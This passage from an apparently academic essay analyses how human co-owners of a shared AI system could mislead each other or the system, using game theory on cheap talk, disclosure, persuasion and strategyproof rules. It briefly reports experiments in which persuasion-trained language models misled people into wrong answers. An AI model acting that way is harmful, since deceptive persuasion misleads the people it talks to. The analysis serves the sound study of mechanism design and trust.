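Lying after the agreement can benefit Alice if the owners reopen it, but Bob must consent again, and his decision depends on what he would get under the existing policy. Suppose Alice did not lie before they signed with equal weights, when Bob thought the probability of red was 0.5. The policy gives him half of the cake if it is red and all of it if it is green. If Alice then lowers his probability of red to 0.1, he expects 29 from this policy and 27 from the even bet, so he refuses to change. As long as Bob thinks red is less likely than Alice does, no other policy is better for both of them.

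The outcome is different if Alice and Bob agreed about the colour when they signed, so that the robot halves every cake. Once Alice has moved Bob's belief to 0.1, he too prefers the even bet and will gladly sign the change. In this example, a later lie can undo the agreement only if the owners shared the same belief when they signed it. Owners who plan to review their system's policy every year give each other a new opportunity to mislead at each review.

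### Priors that are neither known nor settled

Critch and Russell assume that the owners know each other's priors and have finished learning from each other. A lie breaks this assumption in a way that depends on who appears to be telling it.

Suppose Alice tells Bob that she expects a green cake. If the robot's programmers believe her too, the policy gives both owners a 0.1 probability of red. The owners then have no disagreement to bet on, so the robot halves the cake and Alice gets 20, the same as if she had been honest. To win more, she needs the policy to use her real belief while Bob thinks she holds another. In that case Bob does not know her prior, and he might wonder why someone who expects green is asking for the whole cake if it is red.

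The forged order works better if it seems to come from somebody else. Alice can then say openly that she is 90% sure of red and pretend that the order has failed to convince her. Bob knows her prior, so the disagreement looks sincere, but he would change his mind if he learned who forged the order. Critch and Russell's footnote allows for a persistent disagreement only if the system cannot mediate it, and a system with information about the forgery could end this one by telling Bob. Critch says in the interview that, in his experience, when a disagreement seems persistent, longer conversation always uncovers some confusion, miscommunication or difference in information, so Alice would want to end the conversation early.

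The theorem holds for any two priors, even if one is based on a forgery. The resulting policy is still Pareto optimal by the beliefs the owners hold when they sign. But Critch wanted Pareto optimality so that no party would end up needlessly below its fallback, and a deceived owner can still end up there. Bob may give up a guaranteed half of the cake, worth 20, for a bet that is worth 3 to him by the deceiver's probabilities.

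Even without deceit, owners may not know each other's priors. A referee of the paper by Desai and colleagues objected that people may be unwilling or unable to state their beliefs precisely enough for the method to work. *Bargaining Over Bets* examines whether any mechanism can get two people to sign an efficient bet when their priors are private but both know the distribution from which each prior is independently drawn. This setting does not cover Alice's lie, because she has chosen Bob's prior herself. Whether Bob would believe her, knowing that she gains from his error, is a separate question.

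### How far a misled owner can fall

Bob can limit the damage by keeping some belief in Alice's view. Suppose that after hearing everything, he leaves a share e of his prior on her model of the world and puts the rest on the false one. His probability for any series of observations is then at least e times hers, because the rest of his prior can only add to it. The weights move according to the ratio of the two probabilities, so the odds can never move against him by more than a factor of 1/e.

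If the share is 5%, the limit is 20 to 1. An owner who starts with half the total weight keeps at least 4.8% of the total, however long the system runs.

The inequality is well known. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) derives it for forecasts that combine several models. The log of the probability that the combination gives to what happened is at most log(1/w) lower than that of any model to which it gave weight w. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, obtain the same 1/w limit for players who give some weight to their opponents' actual strategies. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove the inequality for their betting market and point out that it holds even if an adversary chooses the outcomes. Because of this inequality, Alice could not push the odds past 20 to 1 by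 hanging red lamps over every cake.

In the shipment example, Alice outweighed Bob by more than 20,000 to one after 500 shipments. If Bob had put 5% on her model, she would have outweighed him by at most 20 to 1. In the experiment by Desai and colleagues, a single slip on the ice cut Owner 1's weight to zero. If Owner 1 had put 5% on the slippery model, the slip would have moved the odds by only 20 to 1. Bob would also benefit more from his remaining weight, because his updated beliefs would move toward Alice's model as shipments confirmed it, and the system would stop making plans for him based on the false one.

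Bob gives up little for this protection. If his other model was right, keeping 5% on Alice's lowers the probability he gave to the observations by at most a twentieth. In the shipment example, two or three shipments would typically make up the difference.

But he must put that share on her model as a whole rather than average her forecast into his own each time. If Bob says 0.505 for every shipment (95% of his own 0.5 plus 5% of her 0.6), he still falls behind by about 9,000 to one after 500 shipments. Beygelzimer and colleagues describe similar caution in betting. Someone who stakes only a fraction of what the Kelly rule advises bets as if they followed the rule fully but held a belief between their own and the market's.

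The 1/e limit gives Bob little protection against one large bet. If he puts 5% of his confidence in Alice's model and the rest in a false one that gives red a probability of 0.1, his own probability of red is 0.14, and he still signs the even bet. He would need about 44% in her model to avoid it. The lie itself also lowers his confidence in her model. If he began with equal confidence in the two models and the forged order seemed 19 times as likely under the false one, he would have 5% left in Alice's. A more convincing forgery would leave him with less and raise the limit.

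Research on markets supports keeping some weight on the truth over the long run. Blume and Easley found that, other things being equal, people in markets with complete trading have an advantage if they learn by Bayes' rule and their priors do not exclude the truth. Among these learners, survival also depends on the size of the set of possibilities they consider, so leaving room for every model he can think of would protect Bob but also put him at some disadvantage.

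### Owners who want the same thing

All these gains come from winning priority, which matters only if the owners want different things. Suppose Alice and Bob also want the robot to buy decorations before the cake arrives, and each gets 30 if the decorations match the cake and 0 otherwise. Because their utilities are the same, the robot in effect acts on the average of their beliefs. With equal weights, it buys red decorations as long as Bob's q is above 0.1. By Alice's probabilities, each owner's expected payoff is then 27. If she pushes q below 0.1, the robot buys green decorations and the expected payoff falls to 3 each. Alice therefore cannot gain by convincing Bob that the cake will be green, and she can seriously harm them both.

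Owners who share goals can still have a motive to deceive each other. *Slow persuasion* observes that people with different priors typically have a conflict of interest even when their objectives are the same. If Alice is 60% sure of red and Bob is 30% sure, the robot averages their beliefs to 45% and buys green decorations. Alice would like to raise Bob's confidence in red above 40%, and if honest argument fails, she may be tempted to forge an order for a red cake. She would be deceiving him to make him agree with her, and if she is right, he benefits too. The conflict does not arise when one action is best whatever anyone believes. In a three-action example from *Slow persuasion*, someone who shared the persuader's payoff would choose the highest action at every belief.

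Partners in a joint venture usually share some aims and compete over others. Suppose the robot both buys the decorations and divides the cake, and Alice is again 90% sure of red. She would want Bob's probability of red to end up between 0.1 and one third. He then prefers the even bet to a guaranteed half, so she expects 27 from the cake, and the robot still buys the red decorations she thinks are right for both of them. If her lie is too persuasive and lowers his probability to 0.05, she gains 7 on the cake compared with honesty but loses 24 on the decorations.

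## Whether a wary partner can be misled

The gains calculated so far depend on Bob believing what Alice tells or shows him. A wary Bob would know what she wins if he expects green, so he would question her motives. How much he should believe her depends on whether she only talks, offers a bet, shows him a document or arranges a test.

### When talk is cheap

Economists call a statement *cheap talk* if it costs nothing to make, binds nobody and cannot be checked. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses a sender who has private information and a receiver who acts on the sender's message. The two want somewhat different actions, and the receiver knows it.

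Suppose the robot needs a repair that costs between 0 and 100, with every amount equally likely, and only Alice knows the cost. Bob sets the budget and wants it to match the cost, while Alice wants it to be 10 higher. Each loses the square of the gap between the actual budget and the one they wanted. If Bob believed her figures, Alice would add 10 to them. If he then subtracted 10, she would add 20, so he can't rely on an exact figure from her.

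Bob can rely on a vague report from Alice. Suppose she says only whether the cost is above or below 30, and Bob sets a budget of 65 or 15, the average cost in each case. If the cost is exactly 30, she wants a budget of 40, which is equally far from both. If the cost is lower, she prefers 15, and if it is higher, she prefers 65, so she has no reason to lie. Crawford and Sobel proved that in every equilibrium the sender reveals only which of several ranges the number falls in. If Alice wanted 1 more than the cost, up to seven ranges would be possible. If she wanted 25 more, Bob could learn nothing from her. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) identifies errors in the proof that such equilibria exist and gives a correct proof, so the theorem still holds.

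A bet leaves even less room for honest talk. Suppose Alice has seen the cake and Bob has not, and he can choose between halving it and the even bet on its colour. She wants him to bet if the cake is red and refuse if it is green, but he would be better off doing the opposite. If one statement of hers made him more likely to bet than another would, she would make it only when the cake was red. Bob would work this out and refuse. So in equilibrium, nothing Alice says affects his choice, and he bets only if he already thought the probability of red was below one third.

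The result changes if the owners also share an interest. Suppose Bob buys the decorations as well, and each owner gets an extra 30 if they match the cake. If the cake is red, telling the truth gets Alice half the cake and matching decorations, worth 50, while a lie that Bob believes gets her the whole cake and the wrong decorations, worth 30. If it is green, the truth gets her 30 and a lie 20. She does better by being honest in both cases, so Bob can believe her. This works as long as matching decorations are worth at least 20 to her. It is consistent with Sobel and Crawford's general finding that, if the parties coordinate on the most informative equilibrium, the receiver does better the more similar their preferences are.

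### An offer to bet as evidence

Bob can also learn from what Alice wants to sign. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) proves that if two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those probabilities must be equal. In a passage quoted by Econlib, Cowen and Hanson explain that another person's opinion is a powerful summary of everything that person knows. If Alice and Bob both started at 50% and she is now at 90%, she must have seen something that would have moved him to 90% too. Unless he has evidence of his own, he should move to 90% without asking what she saw.

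Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, applied similar reasoning to trade. If traders already hold a Pareto optimal allocation and then receive private information, their only reason to trade is the hope of a profitable bet. But anyone's willingness to take the other side is a sign that the bet is a bad one. Milgrom and Stokey proved that risk-averse traders will not trade under these conditions.

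Their numerical example works well with the cake. Alice and Bob consider a bet in which he pays her a dollar if the cake is red and she pays him a dollar if it is green. There are five possible clues to the colour:

| Clue | How often it occurs | Probability of red | What Alice can tell | What Bob can tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 80% | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 20% | 25% | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 10% | 50% | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
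| 4 | 20% | 75% | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 25% | 20% | 5 | 4 or 5 |

Suppose the clue is number 3. Alice knows only that it is 3 or 4, which makes red two-thirds likely. Bob knows only that it is 2 or 3, which makes green two-thirds likely. If each considers only their own evidence, both accept the bet.

But Bob would refuse after clue 1, because he would know that the cake was probably red. So if Alice has narrowed the clue to 1 or 2 and Bob is willing to bet, the clue must be 2, which is bad for her, and she should refuse. By the same reasoning, Bob should refuse when he has narrowed it to 4 or 5. After clue 3, Alice knows that Bob would have refused after clue 4, so she can infer from his willingness to bet that the clue is 3 and the odds are even. Bob can infer the same from her willingness. If they dislike risk even slightly, neither will bet.

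Milgrom and Stokey require the traders to read the evidence the same way, meaning they agree on how likely each clue is if the cake is red and how likely it is if the cake is green. The traders can start with different beliefs about how likely red is. Owners who already have a Pareto optimal policy and read evidence the same way should therefore be suspicious if a partner wants to reopen the agreement because of something that partner learned privately.

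The theorem helps Bob less before the first agreement, because the owners do not yet have a Pareto optimal arrangement. Alice may be eager to sign because a joint system is cheaper or safer than two separate ones, and Bob cannot easily tell whether that is her reason or whether she wants to win a bet. The theorem also helps him only if he has considered that she might deceive him. If it never occurs to him that a bakery order could be forged, he will treat a forged order as evidence from the baker.

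### Critch's objection

In their interview, Filan asked Critch whether Aumann's theorem made it crazy to build a theory on people who disagree. Critch replied that the theorem was an important starting point but that both its assumptions were far from true. He said that if an assumption requires a 1 on some scale of agreement, real people reach about 0.3.

Critch thinks of a person's prior as something old, formed before that person had met many other people. People differ in their genes and culture, and even well-educated adults may have dealt mainly with others from their own culture. On common knowledge, he gave the example of two people who argue about whether AI systems should respect privacy. They eventually reduce the argument to a prediction about whether people without privacy will end up distressed. But they may mean different things by "distressed", since one of them may count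 feeling a bit sweaty. They go home thinking they know what they disagree about, and they may both be wrong. Critch added that no physical agent is a perfect Bayesian, because people and computers change their beliefs by thinking, without any new observation.

This is a good reason to doubt that rational owners will always refuse to bet, but it also gives a deceiver more opportunities. If Bob believes that Alice expects red because of her upbringing, he learns little about the cake from her confidence and can sensibly bet against her. If she expects red because she has seen the order, he should refuse. Alice would therefore like him to think that their disagreement is cultural or philosophical. Disagreements about the long-run effects of AI often seem to be of this kind, so a partner whose view came from relevant test results could present it as a general outlook.

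Critch's second point also counts against his theorem, which assumes common knowledge of the owners' priors. If people rarely know exactly what they disagree about, owners may sign bets that neither properly understands, even when nobody has lied.

### Facts that can be proved

Some claims come with proof, such as an audited account or a test the partner can repeat. An owner can withhold this proof but cannot falsify it. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, showed that a sufficiently sceptical partner can make withholding it pointless. He credits Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument.

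Suppose Alice contributes data to a shared system, and Bob will give her more weight the better he thinks the data are. An auditor has graded the data from 1 to 5, with every grade equally likely, and Bob knows that Alice has a certificate showing the grade. If she withheld it whatever the grade, he would assume the average, 3, so she would do better to show a 4 or a 5. Once he expects that, a withheld certificate means a grade of 1 to 3, which averages 2, so she would also show a 3. A withheld certificate then means a 1 or a 2, so she would show a 2 as well. That leaves only a grade of 1, which she gains nothing by withholding. Economists call this process *unravelling*.

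In Milgrom's model, a salesman may make vague reports but not false ones, and the buyer assumes that anything withheld is as bad as it could be. Milgrom points out that this is demanding, because the buyer must in effect be able to check the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggests modelling a salesman who may have less information than the buyer suspects, but does not pursue the idea.

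Suppose, in the example, that there is a 50% chance the data were audited, and Alice cannot prove that they weren't. If she has a grade of 1 or 2, she keeps quiet, and Bob cannot distinguish her from an owner with no certificate. His best estimate after silence is about 2.6, so he treats an owner with the worst possible data as almost average. An owner who wants to withhold information therefore benefits if her partners do not know what tests she has run.

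Too much evidence can have a similar effect. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few of the available facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst he was shown. A partner with a week to read a thousand documents is in much the same position as the buyer.

Unravelling also requires Bob to know which way Alice would like to mislead him. She always wants her data to look better, so he knows how to interpret her silence about it. But in the cake bet, she wants him to expect green if she has seen a red cake, and red if she has seen a green one. If she says nothing in either case, he learns nothing about the colour from her silence. He can still learn something if she proposes the bet.

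### True evidence chosen to persuade

The baker's phone calls helped Alice because she chose the evidence, and choosing the evidence can help even when both sides start from the same prior. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who decides which investigation to conduct and must report the full result. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, while the prosecutor always wants a conviction. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty.

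Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent. The judge would acquit everyone with no investigation and convict 30 with a perfect one. The prosecutor gets the most convictions from an investigation that incriminates all 30 of the guilty and also 30 of the innocent. Half of the 60 people incriminated are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict, so she convicts all 60 even though she knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

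A company that wanted a hesitant partner to join a shared system could design a safety test in the same way. Suppose 30% of designs are safe, and the partner will join if a design is at least 50% likely to be safe. The company would choose a test that passes every safe design and three in seven unsafe ones, and the partner would join 60% of the time.

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, the investigation leaves the judge no better or worse off. She is right about 70 defendants out of 100, the same as if she had acquitted everyone. This protection from harm depends on the prosecutor and the judge having the same prior. In the baker example, Alice and Bob have different priors, and by Alice's probabilities the phone calls lower Bob's average from 21 to 7.5.

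The prosecutor also needs to know the judge's prior accurately. If the judge thinks that 29% of defendants are guilty, the same investigation raises her belief in a defendant's guilt to only 48.8%, and she acquits everyone. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies an inexperienced prosecutor who does not know the prior, and identifies signals that hold up against the least favourable prior when there are two possible states of the world. An owner who keeps their exact beliefs private is therefore harder to manipulate with tailored evidence, but a shared system that follows Critch and Russell's rule needs those beliefs as inputs.

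### What people do in experiments

In all these models, Bob works out what Alice would do in every situation. Real people are less thorough, and more honest than the models assume.

In *Deception*, Gneezy (2005) ran a game in which only the sender knew what two options would pay. The sender told the receiver, truthfully or not, which option would earn the receiver more, and the receiver chose one. The sender always earned more by lying if the receiver believed the lie. When a lie would gain the sender $1 and cost the receiver $1, 36% of senders lied. The share was 17% when the receiver would lose $10 instead, and 52% when the gain and loss were both $10. About 78% of receivers followed the advice they got. Nobody had told them how the sender's payoffs compared with theirs, so they had less reason for suspicion than Bob has.

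In many later experiments, people often stayed honest at their own expense. *The moral cost of lying* (2020) lists several in which a significant share of participants told the truth when lying was clearly in their interest. Some people refuse to lie even when the lie would benefit others. *Overcommunication in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (Cai and Wang, 2006) tested Sobel and Crawford's model in the laboratory. Senders revealed more, and receivers relied more on what they were told, than the equilibrium predicts.

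When enough people are honest, trust is reasonable, and liars can exploit it. Suppose Bob thinks the cake is equally likely to be red or green, and Alice has seen it. She tells him its true colour if she is honest and the other colour if she is dishonest. When she says that it is green, his probability that it is red equals his probability that she is dishonest. He should take the even bet if this is below one third. The lying rate was above one third in two of Gneezy's three versions and well below it in the other. The stakes and the setting were very different, but the comparison suggests that neither trust nor refusal is obviously foolish.

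People seem to be worse at interpreting silence. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested disclosure in a game with one sender and one receiver. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and on average they predicted the receivers' actions accurately. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders had withheld, unless they got repeated feedback. Owners of a shared system might not get that feedback, because they might agree on a policy once and not find out for years what a partner had withheld. Withholding information may be safer than lying for an owner who wants to deceive a partner, since it works on people who would have noticed a lie.

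An owner could also use an AI model to do the persuading. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models in conversations with 76,977 people about 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. Both had a larger effect than tailoring the arguments to the individual. Across the 466,769 factual claims checked, the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

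*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment closer to Alice and Bob's situation. Participants in a quiz earned money for correct answers while a person or a model tried to talk them into a particular answer, which was sometimes wrong. The human persuaders also earned money for succeeding. Participants gave the answer a model argued for about 68% of the time and the answer a human argued for about 60% of the time. When the model argued for wrong answers, accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points. The models in both experiments were weaker than those available now.

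These experiments show that ordinary people, in short conversations about matters of modest importance to them, are easier to mislead than the theory implies. It is unclear how company lawyers or treaty negotiators would fare. These experts have time, staff and sources of their own, expect the other side to act in its own interest, and can have an AI model check what a partner tells them. But they also face professional persuaders with far more to gain, and may have to judge claims about a partner's technology that only the partner can test. Experience helps mainly if it comes with feedback, and few people have ever negotiated over a powerful shared AI system.

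### The price of suspicion

A partner who guards against lies also discounts true statements. Deimen and Szalay (2017) study an expert who chooses what to learn and then either advises a decision-maker or makes the decision. If the expert learns only what serves their own interest, the decision-maker discounts the advice, and information is lost. Letting the expert decide avoids this loss, but the expert then acts in their own interest. They identify problems in which the expert chooses to learn things that are equally useful to both, and in these problems advice works better than handing over the decision.

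Suppose there is a 20% chance that a supplier to the shared system is about to fail. Switching suppliers costs each owner 10 and saves each of them 30 if the failure happens. Alice can find out whether it will. An honest Alice warns Bob only if the supplier is failing, but a dishonest one, who has a stake in a rival supplier, always warns him. If Bob thinks she is equally likely to be honest or dishonest, a warning raises his estimate of the chance of failure to one third, and switching breaks even on average. If he trusts her any less, he ignores her. If Alice is honest, each owner then loses the net 20 that switching would have saved whenever the supplier fails, or 4 on average. Bob would also lose 4 on average if he believed a dishonest Alice.

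*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) gives pandemics as a case in which governments need to communicate reliably about sensitive matters, such as whether a disease has broken out or how well their hospitals are coping. It calls for more AI research on parties whose interests partly conflict, where problems of trust and deception arise. Owners of a shared system would also have sensitive matters to report to each other, including faults in the system. If the policy rewards an owner for a partner's mistakes, the partner has reason to doubt that owner's warnings and may ignore a true one.

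## Lying to the system about one's own beliefs

Alice can also lie about her own beliefs to whoever programs the robot, without trying to change Bob's. A NIPS (2018) referee thought that the reward for accuracy "eliminates the problem of cheating".

The argument is correct for an owner who wants the highest expected log-odds, the logarithm of their weight divided by the partner's. Suppose Alice is 90% sure of red and reports a probability r. The part of her expected log-odds that she controls is

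0.9 ln r + 0.1 ln(1 − r),

which is highest when r is 0.9. This formula is the logarithmic score, a common example of a *proper scoring rule*, meaning a payment for forecasts that is highest on average when forecasters report their true probabilities.

### What Alice should report

Alice wants cake, though, and weight is useful to her only if it gets her more cake. Critch and his co-authors do not calculate the value of a false report, but it follows from their rule. In the table, the starting weights are equal and Bob honestly reports a 0.1 probability of red. Each owner's expectation uses that owner's true belief.

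| Alice's reported probability of red | If red | If green | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | All to Bob | Half each | 2 | 21 |
| 0.05 to 0.2 | Half each | Half each | 20 | 20 |
| 0.2 to 0.55 | All to Alice | Half each | 29 | 18 |
| Above 0.55 | All to Alice | All to Bob | 27 | 27 |

Alice gets 29 if she reports anything between 0.2 and 0.55, compared with 27 if she tells the truth, and Bob gets 9 less. If she is honest, she has 90% of the weight after a red cake, more than the two thirds she needs to get all of it, and 10% after a green one. If she reports 0.5, she has 83% after a red cake and still gets all of it, and 36% after a green one, which is enough to stop Bob from taking everything. The lie lowers her expected log-odds from 1.76 to 1.39, but she loses weight only after a red cake, when she has more than she needs.

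She needs to know roughly what Bob will report. If he reported 0.3 instead of 0.1, her report of 0.5 would make the robot halve every cake, and she would expect 20 instead of the 27 she would have expected by reporting honestly. Critch and Russell's assumption that the owners know each other's priors removes this risk, but it also means Bob would recognise her report as false if he saw it, so the lie works best when owners report in private.

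Bob can do the same. If both report 0.5, the robot halves the cake whatever its colour, and each gets 20 instead of the 27 they would expect if both were honest. Neither can do better by changing only their own report. If Alice raises hers above 0.75, Bob gets all of a green cake and she still gets only half of a red one. If she lowers it below 0.25, he gets all of a red cake. Other pairs of reports are also stable, but the robot halves the cake in all of them. Each owner loses 7 by their own beliefs, but a neutral observer would put a higher total value on the halved cake than on the bet.

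This equilibrium depends on how the robot breaks ties. If Bob reports 0.5 and Alice claims to be certain of red, giving her all of a red cake scores the same as halving it. She gets 18 if the robot breaks the tie by halving the cake, but 27 if it gives away the whole cake, so in the second case she has a reason to stop reporting 0.5. If the robot gives away the whole cake in a tie, Alice can report exactly two thirds and Bob exactly one third, and the result is a stable even bet. The bet is fragile because the robot halves the cake if either report moves any closer to the other.

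The money example, in which each owner's share equals their current weight, has no such jumps. If Bob honestly reports 0.1, Alice's best report is 0.63. Her share falls from 90% to 86% if the cake is red and rises from 10% to 29% if it is green. She values this as much as getting 77% for certain, compared with 72% if she reports honestly. If both owners each choose their best report given the other's, Alice reports 0.75 and Bob 0.25, and each values the result at 67%. With equal weights and opposite beliefs, each owner reports the square root of their true odds, so Alice's odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1. The lies make the bet smaller but don't eliminate it.

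### Fallbacks and untested beliefs

Owners can also exaggerate their fallbacks, one of the two tricks Critch lists. Suppose Alice and Bob could each get half a cake, worth 20, without the robot, but Alice says she could get 28. The owners can satisfy her by having the robot toss a coin before it starts. On heads it follows the even bet, and on tails the policy that gives Alice 29 and Bob 18. Alice then expects 28 and Bob expects 22.5, which he will accept because it is more than 20. If she claimed 29, Bob would get only 18, so he would reject the deal and each would get 20.

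Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, showed that this kind of failure is hard to avoid. They considered a buyer and a seller who each know privately what an object is worth to them. In general, without an outside subsidy, no procedure can make honesty each side's best choice when the other is honest, leave neither worse off for taking part, and complete every trade that would benefit both. For example, suppose Alice's data are worth between 0 and 100 to Bob, with every amount equally likely, and sharing them costs her 40. If she can make one final offer, her best price is 70. If the data are worth 60 to Bob, he refuses, although a deal would have created a gain of 20. The theorem covers private valuations, which include fallbacks, but not disagreements about facts.

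Critch's other example, exaggerating how much the system's decisions matter, does involve beliefs. Suppose the robot can heat only one of two greenhouses on a cold night, and each owner's plants are worth 50 to them. Alice thinks her plants have a 20% chance of dying without heat, and Bob thinks his have a 30% chance. If the robot weights the owners equally, it heats Bob's greenhouse, because his expected loss is 15 and Alice's is 10. If Alice reports 80%, the robot heats her greenhouse instead.

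The referee's argument does not apply here, because a system that rewards accurate predictions deters lying only about beliefs that its own actions test. The robot never sees what the cold would have done to Alice's plants, so she loses no weight for her false report. She can even report honestly about everything the robot will observe, including Bob's greenhouse.

### Rules that make honesty safe

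A rule is *strategyproof* if honest reporting is best for each owner whatever the others report. Economists have studied many such rules for preferences but far fewer for beliefs. Bahel and Sprumont's *Strategyproof choice of social acts* (2020) covers both, and Panda and Pramanik restate its main theorem in *Obviously Strategy-proof Choice of Social Acts* (2026). In the theorem's setting, a group must choose a plan that fixes an outcome for every state of the world. Each member reports how much they value each outcome and how likely they think each state is. There are at least three outcomes, and the rule must work for every combination of values and beliefs that leaves no member indifferent between two plans. It must also be *unanimous*, meaning it selects any plan that is every member's favourite.

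Under every rule that meets these conditions, one member controls each state and gets their favourite outcome there. The rule first sorts the states into groups. Within each group, it divides control in one of three ways:

- The division is fixed in advance.
- One member picks the set of states they think most likely from a menu, and another member gets the rest.
- Two members start with a default division and exchange their shares if both think the other's share is more likely.

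The exchange rule can produce the even bet on the cake. Suppose that by default Alice controls green and Bob controls red. Alice thinks red is more likely and Bob thinks green is, so they exchange, and each expects 27. Neither gains by lying, because the rule uses only which colour each finds more likely. A report of 0.5001 therefore has the same effect as a report of 0.9.

The drawback appears when the owners agree. If both are 90% sure of red, they do not exchange, so Alice expects 3 and Bob 27. The robot never halves the cake, since half a cake is neither owner's favourite outcome. This is not Pareto optimal, because a robot that gave Bob the whole cake with 85% probability and otherwise halved it would still give Alice an expected 3 but would give Bob 28.5. Designers who already knew what the owners wanted might find better rules, because the theorem concerns rules that must work whatever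 the owners value.

Owners might also fail to see that honesty is safe. Panda and Pramanik therefore apply a stricter test, *obvious* strategyproofness, which requires the worst result of being honest to be at least as good as the best result of lying. They prove that dictatorship is the only unanimous rule that passes. The test is hard to pass because an owner can assume that her partner wants different things in the two cases. If Alice is honest, Bob may want something she hates in the states he controls. If she lies and asks for her second choice, he may want her first choice in all of his states.

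That comparison has little bearing on the cake example, where everyone knows that Bob will not ask for Alice to have the whole cake. If their tastes are known, the robot can ask Alice which colour she finds more likely, and then ask Bob. If she falsely answers green, she gets the green cake, worth 3 to her, whereas if she honestly answers red, she gets either 3 or 27. Honesty is therefore safe for her here, and the result is less discouraging for owners whose aims are known than for owners who might want anything.

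Partners in a treaty may also insist that the rule treat them alike. Bahel (2024), in *Anonymous and Strategy-Proof Voting under Subjective Expected Utility Preferences*, notes that no rule can be strategyproof, unanimous and *anonymous* (ignoring who submitted which report). He therefore weakens unanimity to apply only to plans made up of outcomes the rule sometimes selects. The rules that then meet all three conditions split the states into groups and, within each group, either fix the outcomes or choose between two of them.

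Some of these rules use beliefs. In one of Bahel's examples, ten friends must choose between the beach and an amusement park for a day that may be sunny or cloudy. If at least seven prefer the beach, they go there in either weather, and if at most three do, they go to the park. Otherwise all ten vote on where to go if it is sunny, and they go to the other place if it is cloudy. A similar rule would work for the cake, where the two outcomes are the whole cake for Alice and the whole cake for Bob, and each has one supporter. The robot gives red cakes to Alice and green ones to Bob if both vote for that, and otherwise does the reverse. Alice and Bob both vote for it, so they get the even bet without either having a special role.

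A simpler way to stop owners from misreporting their forecasts would be to give the system a single group forecast, formed separately from the group's values. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) considered procedures in which the group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs, its values depend only on their values, and the group adopts any belief that all members share. They proved that such a procedure can be Pareto optimal only if the group's beliefs are always those of one particular member. In the cake example, a robot that weights the owners equally and uses one probability of red for both will halve the cake, whatever that probability is, although both owners prefer the bet. The theorem concerns how to combine beliefs and assumes that members report them honestly.

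### Experts who want influence

*Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017) studies a problem closer to the referee's. A forecaster combines the predictions of several experts, as FiveThirtyEight did with opinion polls. The forecaster gives each expert a weight and, after every event, multiplies it by a factor that depends on the expert's prediction and the outcome. Each expert wants their expected weight to be as high as possible and may report something they do not believe.

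Roughgarden and Schrijvers proved that honesty is always best for an expert if and only if the factor that multiplies the expert's weight is a proper scoring rule. This remains true if experts collude to raise their total weight. A common but improper rule multiplies the weight by 1 minus a fraction of the error, which is the gap between the reported probability and the outcome (0 or 1). Under this rule, an expert who wants more weight will round every forecast to 0 or 1. If one expert's true probability is 0.49 and another's is 1, the forecaster receives a tie of 0 and 1, even though their beliefs together clearly favour the event.

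The update in a Pareto optimal shared system has this form, with the fraction set to 1. The robot multiplies Alice's weight by the probability she gave to what happened, which is 1 minus her error. If she believes an event has probability 0.9 and reports that, she expects her weight to be multiplied by 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. If she claims to be certain of the event, she expects a factor of 0.9. An owner who wanted to maximize her expected weight would therefore exaggerate, so the referee's conclusion depends on assuming that owners maximize the expected logarithm of their weight instead.

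Honesty is sometimes, but not always, the best way to maximise one's expected share of the total weight. Bayarri and Degroot (1989), in *Optimal Reporting of Predictions*, studied experts who choose their reports to maximise their weight after a decision-maker has updated everyone's. They identified the only utility functions for that weight under which honesty is always best, and expected share is not one of them. If Bob reports 0.5 and Alice believes 0.9, she can expect 59.5% of the weight by being honest and 60% by claiming certainty. If Bob reports 0.1 instead, honesty happens to be best for her.

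A rule that makes selfish experts honest can also leave the forecaster less accurate than it would be with experts who were honest anyway. Suppose the forecaster must predict yes or no and suffers a loss for each mistake, while each expert's loss is its average error. If the experts are honest, a forecaster who does not randomise can keep its long-run loss within twice that of the best expert. Roughgarden and Schrijvers found a rule that makes selfish experts honest and guarantees a factor of about 3.4. Selfish experts can exploit the usual rule, which has a factor of at least 4 in the worst case. With randomisation, the factor is 1 for honest experts and 2.62 for the best rule they found that makes selfish experts honest. They also proved that, under mild conditions, selfish experts always cause some extra loss that does not vanish over time. If the loss is instead the square of the error,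 the usual rule already makes honesty best for an expert who wants a high expected weight.

*Regret* is the difference between the forecaster's total loss and that of the best expert. *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (2020) points out that experts can gain influence by misreporting under standard rules that multiply weights, and constructs other rules under which honesty is best and the regret per prediction shrinks toward zero. It tests these rules on forecasts from a FiveThirtyEight contest. The paper mostly considers experts who care only about their influence on the next prediction, and experts who plan further ahead raise additional problems. Sadeghi and Fazel (2023), in *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts*, pursue the same two aims when the forecaster can choose several experts at once. They show that using the one-expert method here is neither efficient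 nor effective.

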